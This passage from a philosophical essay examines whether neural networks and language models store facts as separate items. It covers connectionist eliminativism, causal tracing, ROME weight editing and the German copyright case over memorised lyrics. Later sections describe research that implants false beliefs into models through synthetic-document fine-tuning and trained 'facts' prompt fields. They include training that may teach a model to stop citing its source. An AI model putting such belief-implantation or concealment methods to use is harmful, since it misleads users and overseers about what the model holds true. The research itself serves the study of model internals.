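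In his 2022 chapter, Toon had already discussed a different question about animals, whether we can ascribe beliefs to them. He says we can, up to a point. A dog behaves in some ways as if it had a note of where it lives, though it can't tell anyone the address. His view still suggests an answer to Foster. If the patterns in behaviour are real, a chimpanzee could respond to them without having any metaphor for them. We would then need the metaphor only to talk about beliefs, and Toon would have to accept that much of our understanding of other people involves no pretence.

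*Folk psychology as collective imagination* (2025) is more sympathetic, and treats the pretence as a shared practice that has become part of people's habits and surroundings. This helps explain why nobody feels they are pretending. It also makes the practice look less like make-believe and more like an ordinary way of using words.

### How the accounts compare

| Account | Is "she believes that p" literally true? | What would make it false? | Does it require separate inner items? |
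|---|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | Yes | She has no inner sentence that means p and works as a belief, and could not readily derive p from others that do | Yes for explicit beliefs, but not one for each implicit belief |
| Dispositionalism | Yes, though it may fit her only in part | She is not disposed to speak, act and react as if p were so | No |
| Interpretationism | Yes, in the way that a statement about a centre of gravity is | The best interpretation of what she does leaves the belief out | No |
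| Mental fictionalism | No, but it conveys a literal truth about her | She does not behave as if she had a note saying p | No, it requires only the pretence of them |

Suppose neuroscientists examined your brain completely and found nothing that corresponded to any single belief. Representationalists would have to conclude that you had no explicit beliefs, and so nothing from which to derive your belief about zebras. On the other three accounts, your friend would still have been right yesterday. If researchers instead found a separate item for every fact you had ever learned, Fodor would be largely right about those facts, but there would still be no item for the belief about zebras.

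## Whether a neural network holds its knowledge as separate items

Nobody can yet count the facts in a human brain, but researchers can inspect a neural network. The first mark of a store is that its items are separate. A network with only two weights can show how a system lacks this feature and still gets each fact right.

### Two house numbers in two weights

Suppose we want a network to give the house numbers of two people. Your parents live at number 3 and your dentist lives at number 1. The network takes two numbers as its input, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. Each question therefore needs its own pair of input numbers, which engineers call a key. Let your parents' key be (1, 1)/√2 and your dentist's key be (1, −1)/√2. (Dividing by √2 gives each key a length of 1, which keeps the arithmetic simple.)

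The weights (4, 2)/√2 produce both answers. Your parents' key gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3, and your dentist's key gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1. Neither weight is specific to your parents or your dentist, and setting either one to zero makes both answers wrong.

Suppose your dentist now moves to number 2. We can update the network's answer for your dentist alone by changing both weights, to (5, 1)/√2. Your dentist's key then gives (5 − 1)/2 = 2, and your parents' key still gives (5 + 1)/2 = 3.

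This works because the two keys are at right angles. Multiplying them together number by number and adding the results gives (1 − 1)/2, which is 0. The update added one copy of your dentist's key to the weights, and adding any multiple of that key doesn't change the result for your parents' key. We could move your dentist to number 50 in the same way, and the result for your parents would stay the same.

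Other inputs have no such protection. Nobody trained the network on the query (1, 0), but it gives an answer anyway:

| Input | Answer before the move | Answer after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Your parents' key, (1, 1)/√2 | 3 | 3 |
| Your dentist's key, (1, −1)/√2 | 1 | 2 |
| An untrained query, (1, 0) | 2.83 | 3.54 |

The query (1, 0) is an equal mixture of the two keys, so changing the answer to either key also changes the answer to this query. With two weights, the network cannot store a third independent fact. A simple network of this kind with a thousand weights can store a thousand independent facts. If we train it on more than that, we will be unable to change some facts without affecting others.

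The two-weight network shows that associations can be changed one at a time without being stored separately. In a card index, each card has its own place and can be replaced on its own. The network's associations have no separate locations, and changing one can also change the answers to questions we didn't mean to affect. Removal is also a little different. With the weights (3, 3)/√2, the network still gives 3 for your parents but gives 0 for your dentist, which is still an answer, whereas an index with a missing card gives none.

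Sutton (1998), in *Philosophy and memory traces*, uses "superpositional storage" for memory whose contents blend and are not stored independently. He quotes the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky's warning that a network holding many structures may easily produce unwanted memories along with the one we are trying to retrieve.

### An argument that there are no beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs. They start from the way people ordinarily talk. In one example, Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another, Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out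 of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. We assume there is a fact about whether he inferred this from what he knows about the hotel, what he knows about the train, or both.

Ramsey and colleagues infer that everyday psychology requires beliefs to be separate, meaningful, and individually able to cause things, a combination they call "propositional modularity". Most earlier models of memory had it. In one kind, each remembered statement is a labelled point in a diagram, linked to the concepts it involves. A researcher can delete one statement without changing the others, and can check whether a particular search reached a given statement, such as "cats have paws".

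They then built a small network without these features, called Network A, with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded sixteen statements about animals, such as the true "Dogs have fur" and the false "Fish have fleas", as strings of ones and zeros. They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for each of the ten true statements and below 0.1 for each of the six false ones.

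Ramsey and colleagues accept that Network A has, in a clear sense, stored this information. But they could not find any part of the network that stands for "Dogs have fur". Each statement depends on many weights, which also help with other statements. So they think it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one statement played a part in its response to another.

They also trained a Network B on the same sixteen statements plus "Fish have eggs". In a traditional model, the two would have differed by one item, but the differences between these networks were "many and widespread". They add that we treat people who believe that dogs have fur as a psychological kind, whereas the many possible networks that classify "Dogs have fur" correctly may share nothing that we could describe in terms of their weights.

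Widespread differences in weights are weaker evidence than this suggests. When your dentist moved, both weights in the two-weight network changed, yet we could say exactly which fact had changed. Networks usually start from random weights, so even two networks trained on the same sixteen statements could easily end up with very different weights.

Ramsey and colleagues argue that if networks like these turn out to be the best account of human belief and memory, we should conclude that beliefs don't exist, just as chemists concluded that phlogiston, the substance supposed to escape from burning things, doesn't exist. They thought it was too early to tell whether the networks were the best account, and accepted that someone who finds it absurd to deny that there are beliefs could use the argument against the networks. They also required the network to be a theory of thinking itself. If it only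 describes the machinery on which thinking runs, it is no more evidence against beliefs than facts about transistors are evidence against the sentences in a word processor.

Some critics dismissed Network A as a toy and doubted that anyone could train such a network on even a few thousand statements. Language models have since removed that doubt. Others said that Network A could not generalise, but it correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, neither of which was in its training set. A third complaint was that Network A would need retraining to learn one new fact, whereas we can just tell Henry where the keys are. A language model can use a new fact at once if it is in the prompt, but this doesn't change the model's weights.

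### Where else the separate items might be

The items might be separate in a way that is hard to see. Ramsey and colleagues give the example of a word processor, which may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses. An engineer who knew the system could still erase that sentence and no other. They concede that finding such a hidden code in their networks would seriously undermine their argument, but think it is up to critics to show that one is likely.

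The two-weight network does have a hidden code. Its original weights equal three copies of your parents' key plus one of your dentist's. Described this way, the two facts are separate, and your dentist's move changes only the number of copies of the dentist's key, from one to two. The facts are also active separately when the input is your parents' key, because your dentist's part then contributes nothing to the answer. But when the original network's input is (1, 0), both are active. Your parents' part contributes 2.12 and your dentist's contributes 0.71.

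Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, dispute this step of the 1990 argument. They read it as assuming that activating the connections that encode one representation must also activate every other representation encoded in them, and they describe a network as a counterexample. A defender of the argument can object that representations that act separately were never truly distributed. But a system can be distributed under one description and not under another. A ship sailing north-east has only one motion, but we can describe it as moving north at one speed and east at another. In the same way, the two facts are mixed together when we describe the network by its weights and separate when we describe it by the keys.

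We could find this code easily only because we chose the keys and the network just multiplies and adds. Network A has a hidden layer that does more than this, so nobody can use the same arithmetic to divide its weights into sixteen parts. Researchers have to find out case by case whether a large network has a hidden code.

Other critics suggested looking for the separate items in the network's activations. When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. We can treat these values as the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space, with a different point for each statement. Ramsey and colleagues reply that a belief lasts even when the believer isn't thinking about it, whereas an activation pattern ends when the processing does. They add that the network can have only one pattern at a time.

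The critics then proposed that a lasting belief is the disposition to produce the right pattern, which the network has even when idle. Ramsey and colleagues agree that these dispositions last but deny that they are separate causes. They all depend on the same weights, so nobody can say that the disposition concerning the hotel had an effect on one occasion while the disposition concerning the train did not.

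This is true of Network A, but Network A only rates each statement it receives and never infers one from another, which is why we can't say which belief it reasoned from. If a network did infer that the butler was lying, researchers could check whether a pattern for the hotel being closed appeared during the inference, and whether suppressing that pattern changed the result.

### Separate in behaviour, or separate as causes

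Dispositionalists and interpretationists require Henry's beliefs to be separate only in what he does and is disposed to do. After his nap he searches the bedroom for the keys, asks whether anyone has seen them, and otherwise behaves as he did before. This can be true however his brain is arranged.

Alice, another character in the 1990 paper, is a harder case for interpretationists. She wants to send some e-mails and to talk to her research assistant, and she could do either at the office. Ramsey and colleagues say that her wish to talk to the assistant might be what caused her to go, even though she would have gone to send the e-mails if he had been away. So we can't find out whether it did by asking whether she would have gone without it. An interpreter can look for smaller clues, such as whether she goes straight to the assistant's desk. If there are none, interpretationists have to accept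 that there may be nothing more to find out. That result is tolerable, since people with two good reasons for doing something often can't say which one they acted on.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, thinks we can answer the argument without giving up the idea that beliefs are inner causes. She accepts that beliefs are more or less separate, although she points out that someone who forgets that he unplugged the phone also forgets that he unplugged something. She objects that a separate cause need not be a separate part. Ramsey and colleagues would need a further argument to show that a spread-out representation causes nothing, and they don't give one.

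Egan compares beliefs with the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which she says can count as a single item in genetics even if it isn't one in biochemistry. That gene is a poor example, because it differs from the usual one by a single letter of DNA and so is easy to pick out in biochemistry too. A radio is a better example, because every station in range contributes to the current in the aerial and no part of the wire carries only one station. Yet you hear the news because of one station, the one the radio is tuned to. Stations on neighbouring frequencies sometimes interfere, much as your dentist's move affected an unrelated query.

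Egan also argues that ordinary people have no theory of how beliefs are built. Children can ascribe beliefs competently by six or seven, and there is no evidence that they think separate causes need separate parts. She allows that some discoveries would show that people had no beliefs, such as finding that Martians were moving their limbs and mouths by remote control, but a discovery about how facts are spread over a network would not.

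Her reply defends beliefs but not the storehouse picture. Someone who says that Henry believes the keys are in the refrigerator may be making no claim about the parts of his brain. But saying that the fact is stored in him as one item among others does make such a claim, and if his brain were like Network A, the claim would be false on any description of the network we now have.

### Memory without stored records

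The philosopher David Stern welcomed connectionist models (networks of simple units), which Ramsey and colleagues had presented as a threat. In *Models of memory*, Stern (1991) criticises researchers who assume that remembering means retrieving a record, and suggests a connectionist model as a promising alternative. On his reading, which is close to the moderate one, Wittgenstein attacks the idea that information in the brain is structured like language and has a particular location, and so anticipated such networks.

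The two-weight network fits this reading well. It contains no sentence about your dentist and no separate place for your dentist's number, but it gives the number reliably because of how we set its weights. Stern also calls his alternative "non-representational", but that doesn't follow from giving up separate records. Unlike the jottings in Wittgenstein's example, the two weights are enough for anyone who knows the keys to work out both house numbers without running the network. The weights carry the facts jointly, so a network can hold content without separate records.

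### One cause behind many answers

Martin Davies, a British philosopher, proposed a test for tacit knowledge that does not depend on finding anything like a sentence. Suppose a network names the right city whenever it is asked where the Eiffel Tower or the Brandenburg Gate is. It might use one mechanism for all its answers about the Eiffel Tower and another for all those about the Brandenburg Gate, or it might have memorised the answer to each wording separately. Davies would say that only the network with the shared mechanisms has tacit knowledge, because its answers about each landmark have a common cause.

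Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, places tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A system has explicit knowledge if it consults a statement in a database. It conforms to a rule if its outputs fit the rule, which is a very weak condition. For example, the outputs of a network that tells cats from dogs may fit both the rule that cats have pointed ears and the rule that they have slit pupils. Tacit knowledge requires something inside the network that produces the pattern in its outputs, although nobody can read it directly.

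As with Blockhead, the answers alone might not show whether a network uses a shared mechanism or separately memorised answers, but an experimenter could find out by interfering with the network. Changing a shared mechanism should change every answer about the Eiffel Tower but none about the Brandenburg Gate, whereas changing one memorised answer should affect only the response to that wording of the question.

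Davies's test requires all inputs with the same meaning to share some property that sends them through the same mechanism. He thought that networks with distributed representations would fail it. Smolensky had pointed out that a network may represent coffee slightly differently in a cup, in a jar and with sugar, so there may be no single pattern for coffee that all three share. Davies also thought that having a concept requires a common cause of this kind. On his view, someone who has the concept of a bachelor uses the same capacity to infer that Oscar is unmarried as to infer that Elmer is. According to Egan, he concluded that if our minds are distributed networks, we are not believers. Egan answers that everyday psychology includes very little about what having a concept involves, and certainly doesn't require one inner pattern for each concept.

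Budding still requires a common cause but relaxes the requirement of a shared property. A language model represents words as lists of numbers called embeddings, and words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Budding argues that it is enough for inputs with similar meanings to be close together, because the model can then process them in similar ways.

The two-weight network shows how closeness can carry a change over to a reworded question. Suppose (0.8, 0.6), which is close to your parents' key, stands for another way of asking where they live. With the original weights it gives 3.11. If your parents move to number 5, we add two copies of their key to the weights, and the reworded question then gives 5.09 without a separate update. But the same change would happen if (0.8, 0.6) stood for a question about your parents' neighbours. Closeness therefore isn't enough by itself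 to distinguish a rewording from a different question, and the Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate, both famous landmarks in European capitals, may well be close together too.

Budding's evidence that real models pass the test comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change usually held when the prompt was reworded, and it mostly did not affect unrelated facts. Budding considers this evidence convincing but preliminary, because the results were imperfect, the model was an early one, and a common cause might be spread over several layers.

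An edit that changes every answer a model gives about the Eiffel Tower shows that one change can control all those answers, but it doesn't also show that they had one cause before the edit. Similarly, if a teacher tells thirty children to say that the tower is in Rome, all thirty will say so, but each may have learned separately that it is in Paris. To show that the original answers had one cause, researchers would have to find the mechanism that produces them and show that disabling it makes the model fail on every wording of the question.

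Budding uses "tacit knowledge" to mean a structure that causes and explains a pattern of answers. In that sense, "the model tacitly knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" could be literally true even if every weight in the structure also helped store other facts. It would be false of a model that had memorised every wording separately, however well that model answered. Budding does not claim that tacit knowledge amounts to belief, or that a model which has it must possess the concept of a capital city.

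## Whether facts have a place in a language model

A language model might keep its facts in a particular part of the network even if they share weights instead of being stored separately, just as two spoonfuls of sugar stirred into a cup of tea are both in the cup. In the early 2020s, several groups of researchers thought they had found that part.

### Keys, values and knowledge neurons

Most language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers and update that list in layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP, or feed-forward layer, adds a contribution computed from the token's own list alone. The MLP's first set of weights determines which of its units, or neurons, become active, and its second set determines what each active neuron adds to the list.

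In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues suggested that the first set of weights works like the keys of a memory and the second like its values. When a key responds, its value shifts the probabilities of the possible next tokens. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* that one kind of key Geva's group found responded to periods of time that end with the letter "a". A pattern like this is very different from a fact.

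In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues went further, arguing that a model stores a fact, such as that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, in two to five neurons, usually in the topmost layers. They called these "knowledge neurons". To find them, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the probability of the right answer across several prompts about the same fact. When they set those neurons to zero, the right answer became less likely, while the probabilities of other tokens barely changed.

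But an answer can become less likely and still be the one the model gives. Niu and colleagues cite tests by Yao and colleagues in which editing the knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and the set of facts.

### Tracing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place by damaging a model's processing and then repairing one piece of it at a time. They ran each prompt in three ways:

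1. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it correctly continues with "Seattle", and recorded all its activations.
2. They ran the prompt again after adding random noise to the numbers for "The Space Needle". The model had now lost some of the information about what the prompt was about, and usually got the answer wrong.
3. They repeated the noisy run, but at one token and one layer they put back the activation from the first run. If "Seattle" became likely again, that activation must matter to the answer.

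This method is called causal tracing. In one example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt helped, as expected, because the model is about to answer there. More surprisingly, restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the MLPs' contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention's recovered only 1.6.

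Tracing finds important activations, not the weights that produced them. By layer 15, a token's activations include everything the earlier layers have added, so restoring them also restores those layers' work. Meng and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the experiment with that token's MLPs frozen in their damaged state. Restoring the lowest layers then had very little effect, which suggests that the middle MLPs do something essential afterwards.

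They concluded that the middle MLPs retrieve what the model has learned about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could hold any fact equally well. If so, a fact has to be somewhere in the middle layers, but nothing about the fact determines which layer.

### Rewriting a fact

To test their conclusion, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method for changing one fact by changing the weights of one MLP. Their example makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris, though the best-known example of such an edit makes it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

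They treat the MLP's second set of weights, W, as a table that maps keys to values, much as the two weights mapped keys to house numbers. The edit has three steps.

- They find the key, k, for the Space Needle. They run short texts that end with the name, each with a different random opening, and average the activations of the MLP's neurons at the last token.
- They find a new value, v. A search program looks for a list of numbers that would make the model predict "Paris" if the MLP produced it at that token. The program also tries to preserve the way the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle does not turn into something else altogether.
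- They replace W with a new table, W′, that turns k into v:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The term v − Wk is the difference between the value they want and the value the MLP gives before the edit. If we multiply W′ by k, the two copies of (C⁻¹k)ᵀk cancel, leaving Wk + (v − Wk), which is v. The matrix C summarises the keys the MLP ordinarily receives, and they estimated it from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by C⁻¹ steers the change away from directions that many other keys share, so that other facts change as little as possible. When the keys are at right angles and each has a length of 1, C cancels, and the formula is the one we used to move your dentist to number 2.

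Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of false statements to which the model had assigned a low probability. The table compares ROME with fine-tuning (further training) of one layer on the new statement.

| Test on GPT-2 XL | Before editing | After ROME | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new answer is more likely than the old one | 22.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| The same, when the prompt is reworded | 24.7% | 96.4% | 87.9% |
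| For similar subjects, the true answer is still more likely | 78.1% | 75.4% | 40.4% |

These results are impressive, although the test is lenient, because the new answer only has to be more likely than the old one. On average, the new answer's probability was higher by 97.9 percentage points in the original wording and 62.7 in reworded prompts. The edits also affected the model's longer passages. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as an astronomer, the same mistake it had made before the edit.

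On average, edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, where tracing had also found the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as evidence that they had located the facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) later applied ROME to Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer.

### Why a successful edit doesn't show where a fact was

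The agreement disappears for individual facts. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Many of the facts seemed to be outside layers 4 to 9, the usual range for editing, with some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. The success of edits in layer 6 had a slightly negative correlation with the tracing result (−0.13), and in most other layers the correlation was near zero. If editing a fact means overwriting it where it is, edits in layer 6 should have worked best for the facts that tracing placed there.

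Which layer they edited explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing result for the fact raised this only to 94.8%.

On its own, this comparison is a slightly unfair test of tracing, because ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement in every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, leaving hardly any variation to explain within a layer. But they also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left plenty of room for tracing to help, but it never added more than 3.2 points.

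Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

Hase and colleagues found their own explanation puzzling, because other researchers had shown that rearranging a transformer's layers can badly damage it, so it ought to matter where information enters. They also point out that they used only short factual prompts and two models, both much smaller than today's. Their result shows that a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was in the place they edited, but it doesn't show that tracing is wrong about where the information travels.

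Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion about truthfulness. Earlier researchers had used probes to select 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads (units in its attention layers) and adjusted them to make its answers more truthful. The same adjustment worked much less well on 16 heads chosen at random. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible adjustment to each set, the random heads did about as well as the selected ones, or as all the heads together. They also tried adjusting 24 heads one at a time, and five of these were each as effective. Truthfulness is a general tendency, not a single fact, so this experiment doesn't refute Meng and colleagues, but it does show that researchers can easily mistake a place where they can control an answer for the place the answer comes from.

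### What an edit fails to change

Someone who thought the engineer Watts Humphrey went to Trinity College and then learns that he went to Harvard will also change her mind about which city he studied in. Yao and colleagues tested whether edited models draw such conclusions. Niu and colleagues report that the edits carried over to reworded statements about 90% of the time, but to these conclusions only about 50% of the time.

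Niu and colleagues added their own tests of whether an edit carries over to synonyms and whether it works in reverse. After they edited GPT-2 XL to recommend seeing a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". After they changed Canada's capital in the model from Ottawa to Rome, it still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".

That last answer isn't clearly a failure, since the edit did not involve Italy and a person who believed the new statement might give the same reply. The edited model also continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada's federalist system of government", which is stronger evidence of failure.

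These failures may have occurred because the edit changed only part of what the model had learned about a fact, or because the model never had one piece of information that served all these questions, in which case there was nothing for a single edit to replace. Meng and colleagues had already noticed that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and its reverse need separate edits. Unedited models show the same gap. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) cites Berglund and colleagues' finding that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to infer that B is A. This favours the second explanation, at least for reversed statements. But a card index would also need two cards to look up landmarks by city and cities by landmark, so the reversal problem is stronger evidence against a single shared record than against records in general.

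### Whether the patterns are knowledge

Niu and colleagues argue that what researchers find in the MLPs isn't knowledge. They used Dai's method to look for neurons responsible for the grammatical rule that "this" and "that" go with singular nouns and "these" and "those" with plural ones. In BERT, an older language model, they found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural. The method identified the plural neuron in every pairing they tried of a noun with "these" or "those".

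When Niu and colleagues set the plural neuron to zero, plural words they had not used to find it, such as "both" and "several", became less likely. So did "scattered", which occurs more often with plural nouns but isn't a plural word, since one can write "scattered rioting". They infer that the neuron reflects which words tend to appear together rather than the rule of grammar. Suppressing such neurons reversed the model's choice between the singular and the plural in at most 5.2% of cases.

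Niu and colleagues got similar results from causal tracing. They did not find the division of labour between MLPs and attention that Meng and colleagues had described when they applied the method to grammar, or to many individual facts. Niu and colleagues conclude that the MLPs hold "token expression patterns", complex regularities about which tokens follow which, and not knowledge of facts or grammar.

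Part of this argument is weak. Grammar and facts can both be knowledge even though the same kind of neuron underlies them, because knowing that "those" goes with "horses" is part of knowing English. The stronger part is that the patterns are narrow. If a person would see a lawyer about a toothache but a dentist about tooth pain, she hasn't really changed her mind about who treats teeth.

Even this shows only that the edit failed to produce knowledge. Before the edit, the model recommended a dentist for a toothache, for tooth pain and for odontalgia (the medical term), and whatever made it do so may well count as knowledge. Even if knowing is an ability of the whole system, as Kenny holds, the MLP could still be an important part of that ability's vehicle.

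### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

If an edit can be too narrow to count as a change of belief, it would help to have a way to measure how far a change goes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, propose three criteria for what they call belief depth:

- **Generality.** The model should use the implanted fact in related tasks, including distantly related ones. If it believes that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, and not at the correct 350°F, this should affect the code it writes for a smart oven and its estimate of what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment.
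- **Robustness.** The model should keep to the fact when someone tells it to reconsider from first principles, asks it to find the mistake in a text that assumes the fact, or argues against the fact for several turns.
- **Internal resemblance.** The activations for the implanted fact should resemble those for things the model learned in ordinary training. They test this with probes trained to tell true statements from false ones.

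The first two criteria are about dispositions, and a dispositionalist could accept them as a partial stereotype for belief. The third matters more to a representationalist. Robustness is the most questionable of the three, because people often give up a genuine belief when they hear a good argument against it. A model that changes its answer during a debate may have believed the original answer until then. A change is more revealing if it happens as soon as someone asks the model what it "actually" believes.

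Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, using three methods. They asserted the fact in a persuasive prompt, edited the weights directly with a newer method called AlphaEdit, or fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents. These documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, were written as if the fact were true.

Prompting did well on generality but badly on robustness, as the model usually stopped affirming the fact under pressure. Direct editing did badly throughout, often implanting one consequence of the fact without the others. It was at some disadvantage in the comparison because it replaces one short phrase with another, while each implanted fact came with several paragraphs of background that the researchers had to break up into single sentences. But using more rewordings of each sentence didn't help.

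Training on synthetic documents worked much better. Models trained this way applied most of the implanted facts in distantly related tasks and defended them in debate, sometimes trying to persuade the opponent. Longer reasoning before answering made almost no difference in a second model, Qwen3-32B.

This method failed mainly on claims that contradict basic knowledge. One model, trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This is a little like David Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street, where he used different beliefs on different occasions. Simple probes classified most of the implanted claims as true. A stricter test, on a smaller model, looked for any single direction in the activations that separated implanted falsehoods from truths, and it distinguished all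 but the most plausible falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues caution that a model does not necessarily disbelieve a claim that a probe can distinguish from truths. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of those words.

In a further experiment, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how diverse they were. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about the fact roughly as well as models trained on more varied documents, but did much worse on its distant consequences. On the storehouse picture, a stored fact should be available for any purpose, like a card in an index, but how widely the model could use a fact depended on how many kinds of training text the fact appeared in. Training on paraphrases may have stored the fact without teaching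 the model when to retrieve it, but nothing in the experiment requires a stored item of that sort.

### Facts with a place in the prompt

A fact in the prompt literally has a place, but in experiments by Slocum and colleagues, the model easily gave up such a fact under pressure. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a model to fully believe any sentence in a field labelled "facts" at the start of its prompt.

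They generated synthetic documents about thousands of false facts, put each fact in the field before the documents about it, and trained models, mainly Qwen3-8B, to predict the documents. Then they put new false facts in the field. One was that New York City is the capital of Canada and is in the Himalayas, and they tested it by asking roughly how far above sea level Canada's capital is. They counted an answer as showing belief only if it followed the fact and neither the answer nor the model's written reasoning cited the prompt as the source.

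On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after training on 10,000. On questions about causes and on rough estimates, the trained model did almost as well as models that had each learned one fact from synthetic documents. It did less well when the user pushed back, and it often cited the prompt as its source for facts about events after its ordinary training had ended.

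Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean that the model behaves as if it believes. They also looked for signs of doubt with a tool that translates activations in the middle layers into words. When the original model read a false fact, the tool's output often included words such as "wrong" and "mistaken". With the trained model, these words appeared about as rarely as they did for true facts. A second round of training, which penalised the model for citing the prompt, raised the belief rate further, but the researchers warn that it may only have taught the model to stop mentioning its source.

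The labelled field is somewhat like the representationalist's belief box. The trained model shows more signs of doubt about the same false statement when it appears elsewhere in the prompt, so a sentence in the field works like a belief because of its role as well as its content. Unlike Fodor's box, the field has an actual position in the prompt. But the field contains only the sentence, while the model's tendency to treat such sentences as true came from training and so depends on its weights.

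### What would make "the fact is stored here" literal

Suppose an engineer says that a model stores the Space Needle's location in the MLP of layer 15. For this to be literally true, disabling the relevant weights would have to stop the model from giving the location, however the question is phrased, while leaving it able to locate other landmarks. Disabling similar weights elsewhere would have to leave the answer unchanged. Editing the MLP so that the model outputs "Paris" establishes none of this. Successful edits elsewhere wouldn't refute the engineer either, because they could override the stored location without changing it.

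Recent evidence is mostly against the idea that a language model stores each fact in a single place. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* argues that where a model stores a fact depends on the format of the task, and cites work showing that models store facts learned in fine-tuning redundantly across layers. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. But *The Future of Facts* (2026) still takes the older view, describing factual associations as apparently localised in MLP layers. The two views are compatible if "MLP layers" means many of them together.

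The best recent evidence for more local representation concerns subjects rather than facts. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes a search of seven models for "entity cells", single neurons that respond to one person or place. The search used 200 well-known names and found candidates in the early layers of all seven models. The evidence was strongest in Qwen2.5-7B, where activating a subject's cell at a meaningless placeholder could give the model access to facts about that subject. Even a perfect entity cell for Paris would be more like a tab in a card index than a card with a fact on it, because it would lead to everything the model can say about Paris.

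GPT-2 XL typically recalls facts about a subject in its middle layers, while it is processing the end of the subject's name. The tracing experiments support this claim about when and where a step in the calculation happens on average, though not for every fact. The engineer's claim about layer 15 is much stronger, and so far nobody has shown that a fact has that kind of specific location in a language model's weights.

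## Whether a model's weights contain the texts it was trained on

Courts have had to consider whether a model's weights contain song lyrics and photographs, while researchers can leave open where the weights store a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. Copyright gives the owner of a work control over copies of it, so if a model's weights literally contain a song, anyone who copies the weights also copies the song, even if no user asks for it. A filter that stops the chatbot from quoting the song would leave that copy in the weights. If the weights don't contain the song, only the answers that quote it can be unlawful copies. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled on cases of this kind a week apart and seemed to give opposite answers.

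### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, sued two companies in the OpenAI group over the lyrics of nine songs, among them "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach and "Über den Wolken" by Reinhard Mey. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained its models on these lyrics. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), describes how GEMA's lawyers asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o simple questions, such as what the chorus of a song was. Without searching the web, the chatbot answered with altered but clearly recognisable lyrics.

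OpenAI argued that users can provoke a model into producing such text. As an example, it submitted a prompt of thirteen puzzles whose answers, joined together, gave lines from two of the songs. One puzzle asked for six times six, because one of the songs is "36 Grad". The court thought this example helped GEMA, whose lawyers had used simpler prompts. The puzzles give the model the lyrics one word at a time, whereas a title contains almost none of them.

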